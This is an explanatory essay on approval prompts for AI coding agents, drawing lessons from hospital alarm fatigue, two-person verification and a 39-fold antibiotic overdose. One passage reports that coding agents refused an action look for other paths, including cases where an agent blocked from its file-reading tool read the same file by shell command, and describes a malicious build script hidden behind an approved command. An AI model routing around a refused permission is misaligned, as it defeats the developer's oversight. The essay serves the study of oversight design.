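# Alarm fatigue, checklists and two-person rules as guides to human approval of AI agent actions

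## Approval prompts, alarms and second checks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs commands on a developer's computer and reads the output. Before some actions, many agents stop and wait for a person to allow or refuse them. The request they show is called an approval prompt. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators have relied on comparable human checks for decades. Alarms call nurses to a bed, two pilots work through checklists together, and two-person rules forbid anyone to act alone on a critical item. Researchers in those fields have measured how such checks fail. One common failure is alarm fatigue, in which people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who answer many approval prompts.

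### A prompt from a coding agent

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows an example of the prompt a developer sees when the agent proposes a very routine action, running a project's tests. The prompt contains the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the developer's place; and no.

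A plain yes runs the command once. If the developer chooses "Don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule with the project, and later sessions anywhere in that project run matching commands without a prompt. A no blocks the command and normally stops the agent, but if the developer types a reason, Claude Code passes it on and the agent continues with the task. If the developer doesn't answer, Claude Code waits. Anthropic's toolkit for building other applications on the same agent lets a request stay open indefinitely, with execution paused until an answer arrives.

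A refusal with a reason blocks one action but leaves the agent's goal in place. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Often the developer wants exactly that, so that the same job gets done more safely. But the agent can also find another way to cause the effect that the developer refused. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In some, a rule blocked the agent's built-in tool for reading a file, and the agent read the same file with a shell command.

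The prompt also doesn't show everything a command will do. `npm test` runs whatever is in the project's test script, which is not on the screen. Zhong and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent runs `cargo build`, which compiles a program, on a project that includes a malicious component. The component's build script reads the developer's private login key and changes the command line's settings, but the developer who approved the command saw only an ordinary build command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

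How often a developer sees a prompt depends on the product and its settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. OpenAI's Codex instead combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, with a separate approval policy, which determines when it must ask, for instance before it leaves the sandbox or uses the network. Most Claude Code sessions no longer begin in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so an automated reviewer (the second model) handles most of what used to reach a person.

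### Three human tasks

A nurse who responds to a monitor, a developer who answers an approval prompt and an operator who confirms a colleague's valve setting have different jobs that go wrong in different ways, though people tend to call all three "human oversight".

*Alarm Management*, by the safety engineering firm exida, sets out industrial standards that define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition. The condition must require a timely response, so a pump that stops in normal operation does not qualify. The OPC Foundation, an industrial automation body, reproduces a list of standard terms that includes a lesser category, the alert, for conditions the operator can look into when time allows. The list also defines allowable response time, the longest the operator can wait before acting and still avoid the consequence,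 and alarm flood, a rate of alarms beyond what the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes.

Ignoring an approval prompt only pauses the work, whereas ignoring an alarm lets the danger continue, so the prompt has in principle a much safer default. But reading a prompt carefully takes time now, on a task the developer wants finished, while the harm from a wrong approval comes rarely and perhaps weeks later. An ordinary prompt also doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, because it appears when an action belongs to a category that requires permission, such as shell commands.

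*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, draws much the same distinction. It separates systems that let the user decide whether an action is allowed from systems that consult the user after software has detected a violation. The latter are closer to alarms, even if the prompts look identical. A prompt that appears because software has detected a command to delete a critical directory is both an alarm and a proposal, and the person reading it has good reason to slow down.

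Approving actions is also separate from reviewing the finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, stress that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that the agent delivers. A developer could therefore read every line of that code without discovering either problem.

A second check differs from approval prompts and alarms because it can happen when nothing looks wrong and after the action is over. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for nuclear and other energy sites, describes the task as having a separate qualified person check that an operation, or the position of a component such as a valve, conforms to established criteria. This check adds to the care that the first person should already have taken. Sharing the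 task creates a risk of social loafing, in which people make less effort than they would alone. The first person may relax because a check is coming, and the second because a competent colleague has just done the job.

At an approval prompt, the developer's formal job is to approve a proposal. But a developer who assumes that the agent has already weighed the danger will put in only a second checker's effort. If the agent has not weighed the danger, the developer's glance is the only check.

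### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

The catch rate of a checker, human or machine, is the share of dangerous or wrong items that it stops. A false alarm is an alarm over a harmless item. The base rate is the share of all items that are dangerous, and it affects the daily experience of answering alarms more than the other two do.

The numbers in the table are invented. Each row shows 100,000 items checked by the same detector, which most people would call good. It catches 90% of harmful items and also flags 5% of harmless ones.

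| Base rate | Real dangers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The detector is just as good in the bottom row as in the top one, but the bottom row has so many harmless items that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the dangerous ones. People often confuse the share of harmless items that the detector flags, which is 5%, with the share of its alarms that are false, which is 98% in that row. If each alarm takes a minute to look into, the 5,085 alarms in that row take about 85 hours, or nearly an hour for every real danger.

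Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% only increases the share of alarms that are real in the bottom row from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag about 0.09% of harmless items instead of 5%, a reduction of more than fifty-fold. Designers can usually achieve part of that reduction by setting a higher threshold, but then the detector misses more of the real dangers.

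This is why scolding people for alarm fatigue does little good. Someone who works under the conditions in the bottom row and learns to expect that the next alarm will be false will be right 98 times in 100.

Approval prompts can be even worse. Software that halts the agent for every shell command barely filters for danger, so the share of prompts that are dangerous is close to the base rate. It is also hard to tell from the approval rate, the share of prompts that people allow, whether anyone is reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a flawless checker would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97% in Claude Code. To measure the catch rate, someone has to show people known dangerous items and count how many they stop.

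### When two checks beat one

If two checkers each miss a share *m* of errors, and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is *m* × *m*. With *m* at 10%, the first checker misses 100 of 1,000 errors and the second catches 90 of those, leaving ten. This large gain from adding one fairly ordinary checker explains much of the appeal of double-checking.

Everything hangs on "unrelated". More generally,

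share missed by both = *m* × *d*,

where *d* is the chance that the second checker misses an error which the first has already missed. If the misses are unrelated, *d* equals *m*. If the second checker always misses what the first missed, *d* is 1 and the second check achieves nothing. (Analysts of human error grade this dependence in steps between those two extremes.) Put *d* at 80% and, of the 100 errors that got past the first checker, 80 get past the second as well. The second check has stopped 20 errors where it should have stopped 90.

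The second checker's own record would not show this either. If the second checker misses those 80 errors and only 20 of the 900 that the first checker caught, that is 100 missed errors in 1,000, the same 90% catch rate as before. A manager who tested the two people separately would conclude that both were good at the job and would expect ten errors to get past them, when in fact 80 do.

Having the second person watch the first can raise *d*. The U.S. Department of Energy justifies verification on the grounds that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, then explains how easily that independence is lost. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, work the component and tick off the step will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, even though the operator may have misread the label. The remedy is to separate the two people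 by time and distance, so that the verifier arrives later and reads the labels personally. This is an independent check, because the verifier works from the original source without the first person's answer. A primed check is one made after the first person has shared something that may influence the second.

Keeping checkers apart does not fully solve the problem, though, because some errors are harder than others for everyone to catch. Suppose half of all errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each checker misses 20% of the rest. Each checker then misses 10% overall, as before. But 2% of errors (half of 20% × 20%) get past both checkers even if they work separately, which is twice the 1% that *m* × *m* predicts.

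A second approval adds almost nothing when neither person could have seen the error. Suppose two developers in separate buildings are both prompted to approve running `python3 setup.py`, and the script contains malicious code. If they have only the command to go on, working separately and conscientiously doesn't help, because both are relying on the same line of text, which doesn't show what the script contains.

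To assess any human check, we need to know who checks, what they see, how often they have to check, how long it takes, and what happens when they say no. For the `npm test` prompt, the developer who wants the tests run is also the one who checks. They see one line of text and, in Manual mode, a similar line before most of the agent's commands and edits. Checking carefully would mean opening the test script, which takes far longer than pressing a key, and the agent waits while they do it. If the developer says no and gives a reason, the agent looks for another way, which may well lead to another prompt.

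## Patient monitor alarms in hospitals

In January 2010, an 89-year-old heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after his heart slowed over about 20 minutes and then stopped. Someone had left the crisis alarm on his monitor switched off by mistake, according to Kowalczyk (2010), in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*. Lower-level alarms for a slow heart rate still beeped at the central nurses' station and scrolled messages across three hallway signs, but the ten nurses on duty couldn't recall hearing or seeing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010). The family later settled with the hospital for $850,000, according to CBS News' *Mass. General Settles 'Alarm Fatigue' Death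 Lawsuit*.

The investigators inferred fatigue from what the nurses did not remember, so several explanations are possible. The nurses may have stopped noticing the beeps, noticed them but judged them unimportant, or been unable to hear them over the noise of the ward. The hospital's response covered more than one of these. Within a day of the death, it had disabled the alarm off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. It also temporarily assigned a nurse in each unit to listen for alarms.

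The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued the alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* in 2013. It covers 98 alarm failures reported between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 were fatal. The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor without giving a count, but it does give counts for more concrete problems. Someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off in 36 events, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, staff could not hear the alarm everywhere in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. Alarm fatigue may have caused some of these problems, since people tired of a noise tend to switch it off. Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, so the 98 reports can't show how common they are.

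A national goal on alarm safety took effect in January 2014. The Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* describes its two phases, the first to make hospitals more aware of the risks and the second to make hospitals reduce them. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which apply from January 2026, still require hospitals to improve the safety of their alarm systems.

### Every alarm in five intensive care units

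Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 adult intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, such as a note about a noisy sensor signal. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

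Four nurse scientists then judged whether 12,671 of the audible alarms, all for abnormal heart rhythms, were true or false. For each alarm, they looked at ten seconds of the heart's electrical signal from seven angles, called leads, and at any other measurements the monitor had stored, such as arterial blood pressure. An asystole alarm, for example, means the monitor has detected no heartbeat for about five seconds. The reviewers counted it as true if arterial pressure dropped to near zero at the same moment, or if the medical record documented a cardiac arrest. They counted it as false if any lead showed a heartbeat or the oxygen sensor still picked up a normal pulse. When pairs of reviewers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

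By these criteria, 88.8% of the alarms were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. The overall figure depends heavily on one patient, who produced 45% of the alarms the team judged. That patient's heartbeat gave only a weak signal in six of the seven leads. The seventh showed it clearly enough for the monitor to detect, but the software didn't use that lead.

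The reviewers also had better information than a nurse at the bedside, where the screen showed only two of the seven leads. When a patient brushes their teeth, six leads can show a pattern that resembles a lethal rhythm while the other stays normal, and often the normal lead wasn't on the screen. A nurse could print out all seven, but that takes time, and it is usually quicker to go and look at the patient.

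Even a true alarm may need no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, and the UCSF monitors sounded an alarm after six such beats in a row, which can take less than four seconds. Treatment guidelines reserve drugs for episodes that last at least 30 seconds. Of the 502 true alarms for this rhythm, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Drew and colleagues excluded that patient and found that only 12 of the other 168 episodes (7%) lasted 30 seconds or more.

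All 12 long episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with do-not-resuscitate orders. The monitors had sounded 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms in total, so about one in 320 (0.3%) was for one of these episodes. That is far below even the 1.8% in the bottom row of the invented table in the previous section.

According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by the US government, manufacturers program arrhythmia alarms never to miss a true arrhythmia and accept the false alarms that result. Hospitals add more unnecessary alarms through their own settings. UCSF had changed the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment, from a silent message, the factory setting, to an audible warning. It sounded 4,361 times that month, and none of those alarms was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

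### How nurses in Philadelphia responded

Christopher Bonafide, a physician at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues put cameras in patients' rooms to find out what nurses do when an alarm sounds. For their first study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), they filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours. They classified alarms as valid and actionable rather than true or false. An alarm was valid if it correctly reflected the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and also led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable. On a general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

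The team then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared these response times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Time until half of alarms had a response | Time until 90% had a response |
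|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward it hardly changed, and almost all of the difference there came from the slowest responses, some of which took more than an hour. The groups with 80 or more alarms were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The sample was also too small for the team to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, so some other feature of the patients with many alarms or a heavier workload could explain part of the pattern.

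A second study, published in 2017, was large enough to make that adjustment. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, it covered 551 hours of video with 100 patients and 38 nurses, all in one inpatient unit. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or one in 235. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes and reports these differences:

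| Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Any other alarm: 10.4 min |
| Nurse has one patient: 3.5 min | Nurse has more than two: 10.6 min |
| Nurse has under a year's experience: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Patient is on the complex care service: 5.3 min | Patient is not: 11.1 min |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention: 5.5 min | They had not: 10.7 min |
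| No family in the room: 6.3 min | Family present: 11.7 min |

Responses also slowed slightly with each hour of a shift, as a developer's could over a long coding session. But the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, which had made a large difference in 2015, now had no effect.

Nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. The hospital concludes that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. That may be right, but there were at most 50 actionable alarms, and the result could be partly circular. If the team defined "actionable" as in 2015, an alarm could qualify because the nurse treated the patient on arrival. A nurse who comes within a minute is more likely to find something to treat than one who comes after ten, when a brief problem may have passed. To limit this problem, the 2015 definition also included alarms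 that should have led to treatment, but reviewers had to recognise those from video.

### Dulled attention or a reasonable adjustment

Slow responses have two main explanations. One is that repeated alarms dull attention, so a nurse barely registers the next one. The other is that the nurse registers the alarm, roughly estimates how likely it is to matter, and decides how quickly to go. In laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, but that result fits both explanations.

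If alarms dull nurses' attention, nurses should respond more slowly to dangerous and harmless alarms alike, and the delay should grow with the number of recent alarms. If nurses are instead adjusting their effort, their response times should depend on what they know about the alarm and the patient. For example, a nurse would respond faster to a child who needed help an hour ago, and more slowly when a parent is in the room to call for help.

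The 2017 results mostly fit the second explanation. Bonafide and colleagues proposed that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm represents a life-threatening condition. The 2015 result may fit that explanation too, because the researchers counted alarms from the same patient. A nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms that needed no action has good reason to expect the same of the 81st. Some factors don't distinguish between the explanations, though. Experienced nurses may respond more slowly because years of noise have dulled their attention or because they have learned which alarms to discount. A nurse with three patients may be busy with another one.

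Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found a similar pattern in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit. They filmed the rooms of ten infants for nearly 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, for an alarm that lasted longer, and for an infant who was clinically unstable. The number of alarms an infant had was a poor predictor of how often nurses came. The infant with the fewest alarms (75) also had the lowest share answered within 90 seconds, though ten infants are too few to settle whether the number of alarms matters. Longer alarms may get more responses partly because nurses have no reason to walk to a room once the alarm has stopped, and half of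 the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and measured how long staff took to confirm each one. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. It took 128 more alarms per hour to slow the high-severity response by one second, but fewer than five more to slow the low-severity response by the same amount. Staff under pressure therefore kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms, which is hard to explain if the noise had dulled their attention to all alarms.

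On balance, this evidence suggests that adjustment explains more of the slow responses than dulled attention does, but nurses who adjust sensibly can still miss an emergency. In the Boston case the crisis alarm was off, so only lower-level alarms sounded, and staff had learned to discount those. The Joint Commission describes another death from 2010, in which a man's heart rate rose and his oxygen fell for an hour while alarms sounded. Staff came when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. They could evidently still notice an alarm, but they had given the earlier ones too little weight. Kowalczyk (2011) reports that state investigators who examined a death at a third hospital, St. Elizabeth's, found that staff had no sense of urgency about low- and mid-level alarms.

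The two explanations call for different remedies. If noise dulls attention, any reduction in noise should help, as should shorter shifts or a fresh listener. If nurses are estimating the odds that an alarm matters, the remedy has to raise the share of alarms that do. Suppose 10 of a ward's 1,000 alarms matter. Removing half of each kind makes the ward much quieter but leaves the share at 1%. Removing 500 harmless alarms instead raises it to 2%, which is still low enough for a busy nurse to finish another task first. Likewise, showing a developer half as many approval prompts gives them little more reason to read each one unless a larger share of the remaining prompts are dangerous.

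Giving nurses better information about each alarm could help more than reducing the number of alarms. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, most alarms also sent a message to the nurse's phone, but the message contained only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse away from the room had almost no way to judge the alarm except past experience with that patient. In the Dutch unit, more than half of the nurses wanted to see the patient's waveforms on their handheld devices.

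Some researchers doubt that "alarm fatigue" is a single, measurable condition. AHRQ PSNet defines it as desensitisation, a change in a clinician's mind, but researchers usually measure response times or ask nurses for their opinions. The two methods can give different results. The Dutch nurses left most critical alarms unanswered for 90 seconds, yet in a questionnaire they did not report getting more alarms than they could handle. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) adds that researchers have used terms for alarms, alerts and warnings interchangeably, which makes the problem harder to study. Bonafide and colleagues wrote in 2015 that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, and described their own results only as consistent with it.

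### Ways to reduce alarms

The simplest remedy is to have the monitor wait briefly before it sounds and stay silent if the reading recovers. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those. Drew and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of stored data in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%, though nobody had tested the effect on patients.

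Every delay also postpones the alarms that matter. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links low-oxygen episodes of more than 60 seconds to death and disability in very premature infants, so a 30-second delay would take up half of that time. For ventricular tachycardia, Drew and colleagues thought 30 seconds was too long, because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest. A 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms and still given staff an early warning of the worst episodes.

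Wider limits prevent alarms for readings just past a threshold. One UCSF patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour, including silent ones, over a six-day stay. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the repeated rhythm alarm into a silent message. That makes sense for this patient, but a limit of 150 across the whole unit would delay the warning for someone whose normal heart rate is 80.

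Fitting the settings to each patient avoids that problem, but someone has to remember to do it, and nurses at UCSF often left the defaults in place. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that reminds nurses to adjust the settings. If a nurse silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or the reading was past its limit for more than 20% of that time, the monitor displayed a notice suggesting a change of limits. The researchers worried that nurses would come to dismiss these notices, as doctors dismiss alerts that interrupt their prescribing.

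In a 56-bed intensive care unit, the software reduced the alarms it targeted by 4.7%. Blood pressure alarms fell by 16% and heart rate alarms by 9%, but low-oxygen alarms did not fall. The unit had already lowered its oxygen limit and lengthened the alarm delay two years earlier, so the easiest reductions may already have been made. Fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm. This is encouraging, but the nurses surveyed knew about the new software, and Philips, which makes it, had staff on the research team.

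Removing duplicate and harmless alarms had a larger effect on the count. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*, changed the defaults in a 20-bed heart and transplant unit and retrained its nurses. For example, they switched off an alarm for atrial fibrillation because the alarm for an irregular heart rate already covered it. They also switched off several alarms for different patterns of extra heartbeats, and tightened the limit on extra beats per minute to compensate. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day, and about nine-tenths of the fall came from the types the team had switched off. Low-oxygen alarms rose slightly, even though the team had added ten seconds of averaging to stop brief dips from setting them off.

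The nurses' attitudes barely changed. Of the 24 who completed the survey both before and after, no more than six changed their answer on any item, and almost all still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced their trust in alarms. Half wanted more training on the monitors. One would expect these results if nurses respond to how often alarms matter, because most of the remaining 59 alarms a day probably still needed no action. But Sowan and colleagues did not measure response times, so nurses may have reacted faster even though their attitudes stayed the same. AAMI's *Improving the 'Alarm Problem' Will Require Much More* (2018), a roundtable held by a medical technology association, likewise argues that hospitals need to do more than cut the number of alarms.

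Hospitals disagree about which alarms are harmless. After its study, UCSF turned off the sound of its accelerated ventricular rhythm alarm and expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Another hospital had raised the same alarm to crisis level so that nurses would look at each one as it happened. Drew and colleagues objected that there was no reason to disturb staff for a rhythm that patients tolerate well and guidelines say not to treat.

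### Whether fewer alarms mean less harm

None of these trials showed that patients were safer afterwards. Ruppel and colleagues looked for alarm-related harm and found none among 677 patients before the software arrived or 659 after it. The true rate after it could still be as high as about one in 220 (a standard 95% upper limit, three divided by the number of patients). The result therefore rules out only a very large danger. It can't show an improvement, because no harm was recorded before the software arrived.

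A trial would have to be very large to show a reduction in patient harm. If alarm failures seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and new defaults halve that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 patients under each set of defaults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most hospitals therefore measure things they can count within a few months, such as alarms per bed or minutes to respond.

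The 2025 and 2026 studies don't show whether a quieter unit would have fewer deaths. Johansson and colleagues measured how quickly staff confirmed alarms, and the Kenyan team measured the number and duration of alarms. Removing alarms also carries a risk that alarm counts can't measure, because an alarm that no longer sounds can't be recorded as one a nurse missed.

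## A 39-fold overdose that passed every check

Bedside monitors sound when a patient may already be in trouble, but hospitals also use alerts earlier, when a doctor orders a drug, to keep a wrong dose from reaching the patient. In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at UCSF's Benioff Children's Hospital in San Francisco should have taken one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. He took about 38, after the order passed through a doctor, a pharmacist, a dispensing robot and a nurse with a barcode scanner.

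Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician and specialist in patient safety, interviewed the staff involved and wrote about the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). He goes through the chain of events in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he confirms that the hospital gave 39 pills at one time when the correct dose was one. (The order came to 38½ tablets, which many accounts round up.)

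### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a routine colonoscopy, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He already took one Septra tablet twice a day at home, so the hospital only had to continue a known dose.

A resident (a doctor in training) first ordered the drug in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. According to Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist then asked her to change the order to 160 mg, and she typed 160. But the software defaulted to the last unit used, so the order became 160 mg per kilogram. Each tablet contains 160 mg, so this meant one tablet per kilogram for a boy who must have weighed about 38.5 kg.

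The software showed the resident an alert, and she dismissed it. She had just entered the number the pharmacist had asked for, so she had a decent reason to think the dose was right. Alerts were also extremely common. Wachter says in WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, apparently a figure for his whole hospital. Seegert reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, which covers one of Wachter's talks, that many alerts were inconsequential and that the system couldn't distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. An alert for 39 times the right dose therefore looked much like an alert for a dose just over the limit.

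The order went next to the pharmacist. UCSF lets no order pass directly from a doctor's signature to a nurse, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, an extract from Wachter's book. The pharmacist shared a motorhome-sized room with three colleagues, and alerts kept appearing for the other drugs he was handling. He got one for this order too and dismissed it. He had asked for 160, and the number on the order was 160. Wachter attributes the mistake to staff seeing the number they expected and missing the unit. The pharmacist was in effect primed to approve the order, because he knew what number to expect before he looked.

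The hospital had installed its $7 million robot in 2010 to take pills from shelves, seal them in barcoded packages and bind the packages together on plastic rings. The pharmacist told Wachter that pharmacists no longer checked the robot's work because it was so accurate, according to Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr. The robot filled this order accurately too, packing exactly 38½ tablets.

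Wachter thinks a technician filling the order by hand would have stopped partway through and asked the pharmacist about it. That's likely, but people can also miss very strange quantities. PSNet describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The drug came in 250 mg vials, so the misread dose required 32 vials instead of four. The nurse gave it, and the patient died several minutes after the infusion.

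### The nurse's doubt

The nurse at UCSF had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. The dose seemed like a lot to her, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), and she thought of checking with the head nurse but didn't because the head nurse was busy. Wachter adds that she didn't want to look dumb and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process. She also knew that the order had already passed a doctor and a pharmacist, and she expected her barcode scanner to show whether the dose was right.

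She scanned the first tablet. The scanner accepted it as part of the dose and showed that 38 more were needed. She wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research program, then unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and gave them to him. According to Salber, the boy thought he knew why there were so many, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

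He later became anxious and mildly confused, and felt numb and tingly all over. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

The nurse was right to doubt the dose, and a phone call to the pharmacist might still have prevented the overdose. She relied on the scanner instead, which could only compare the tablets with the order. She needed a source that didn't depend on the order, such as the boy's usual dose at home or a drug reference.

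Her trust in the scanner was understandable. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they are used to it being right more often than they are. He raises a similar problem with medical AI in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). He says Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for catching an AI's mistake when the AI was right the last 20 times.

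The hospital's own analysis found several faults, according to a surgeon's summary of the case, *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015). They included an overly complex ordering program, a pharmacy that was too busy and prone to distractions, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, and alert fatigue. The analysis also pointed to a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

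### Checks that took the order as correct

The checks differed in what they compared the dose with, which determined whether they could have caught the error.

| Check | Comparison | Could it reveal a wrong dose in the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Software alerts | Order against dose limits | Yes |
| Pharmacist's approval | Order against the dose he had requested | Yes, if he read the unit |
| Robot | Tablets against the order | No |
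| Nurse's judgement | Tablets against her experience | Yes, if the dose was strange enough |
| Barcode scan | Tablets against the order | No |

The robot and the scanner could not have caught this error even working perfectly, so *d*, the chance that a second check misses what the first missed, was 1 for both.

They do catch other errors, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug. Wachter told PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without barcoding. But a hospital that counts all five checks between the doctor and the patient as protection against errors in the order is overestimating its protection, because only three of them can reveal such an error.

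The Hospitalist gives a slightly different account, in which the safeguards flagged the excessive dose each time and a person decided to keep it. That fits the two software alerts but not the scan. The scan missed the error and, worse, reassured the nurse, the one person who had noticed it. Without a scanner, the nurse might have gone to find a colleague.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case report from a malpractice insurer, describes a similar error that killed a patient at a rehabilitation facility. The patient arrived with an order for digoxin, a heart drug, at ten times the intended dose. The facility's software didn't accept milligrams, so the admitting resident converted the dose to micrograms. The conversion was correct, but because the order was already wrong, the result was 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The software warned the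 pharmacist that this exceeded the maximum daily dose, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without making the call to the doctor that hospital policy required. A nurse then accurately copied the dose into the administration record and gave it.

Developers can make the same kind of check on an AI agent. Suppose an agent misunderstands a request, writes a summary of its plan, and then proposes a command. A developer who compares the command with the summary will find that they agree. To catch the misunderstanding, the developer has to compare the command with the original request.

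### Justified and harmful overrides

The resident and the pharmacist both overrode a correct alert, but many overrides are sensible. A doctor may know that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble, or may plan blood tests to watch for a problem. Override rates, like approval rates, are therefore a poor measure of how often people should have stopped.

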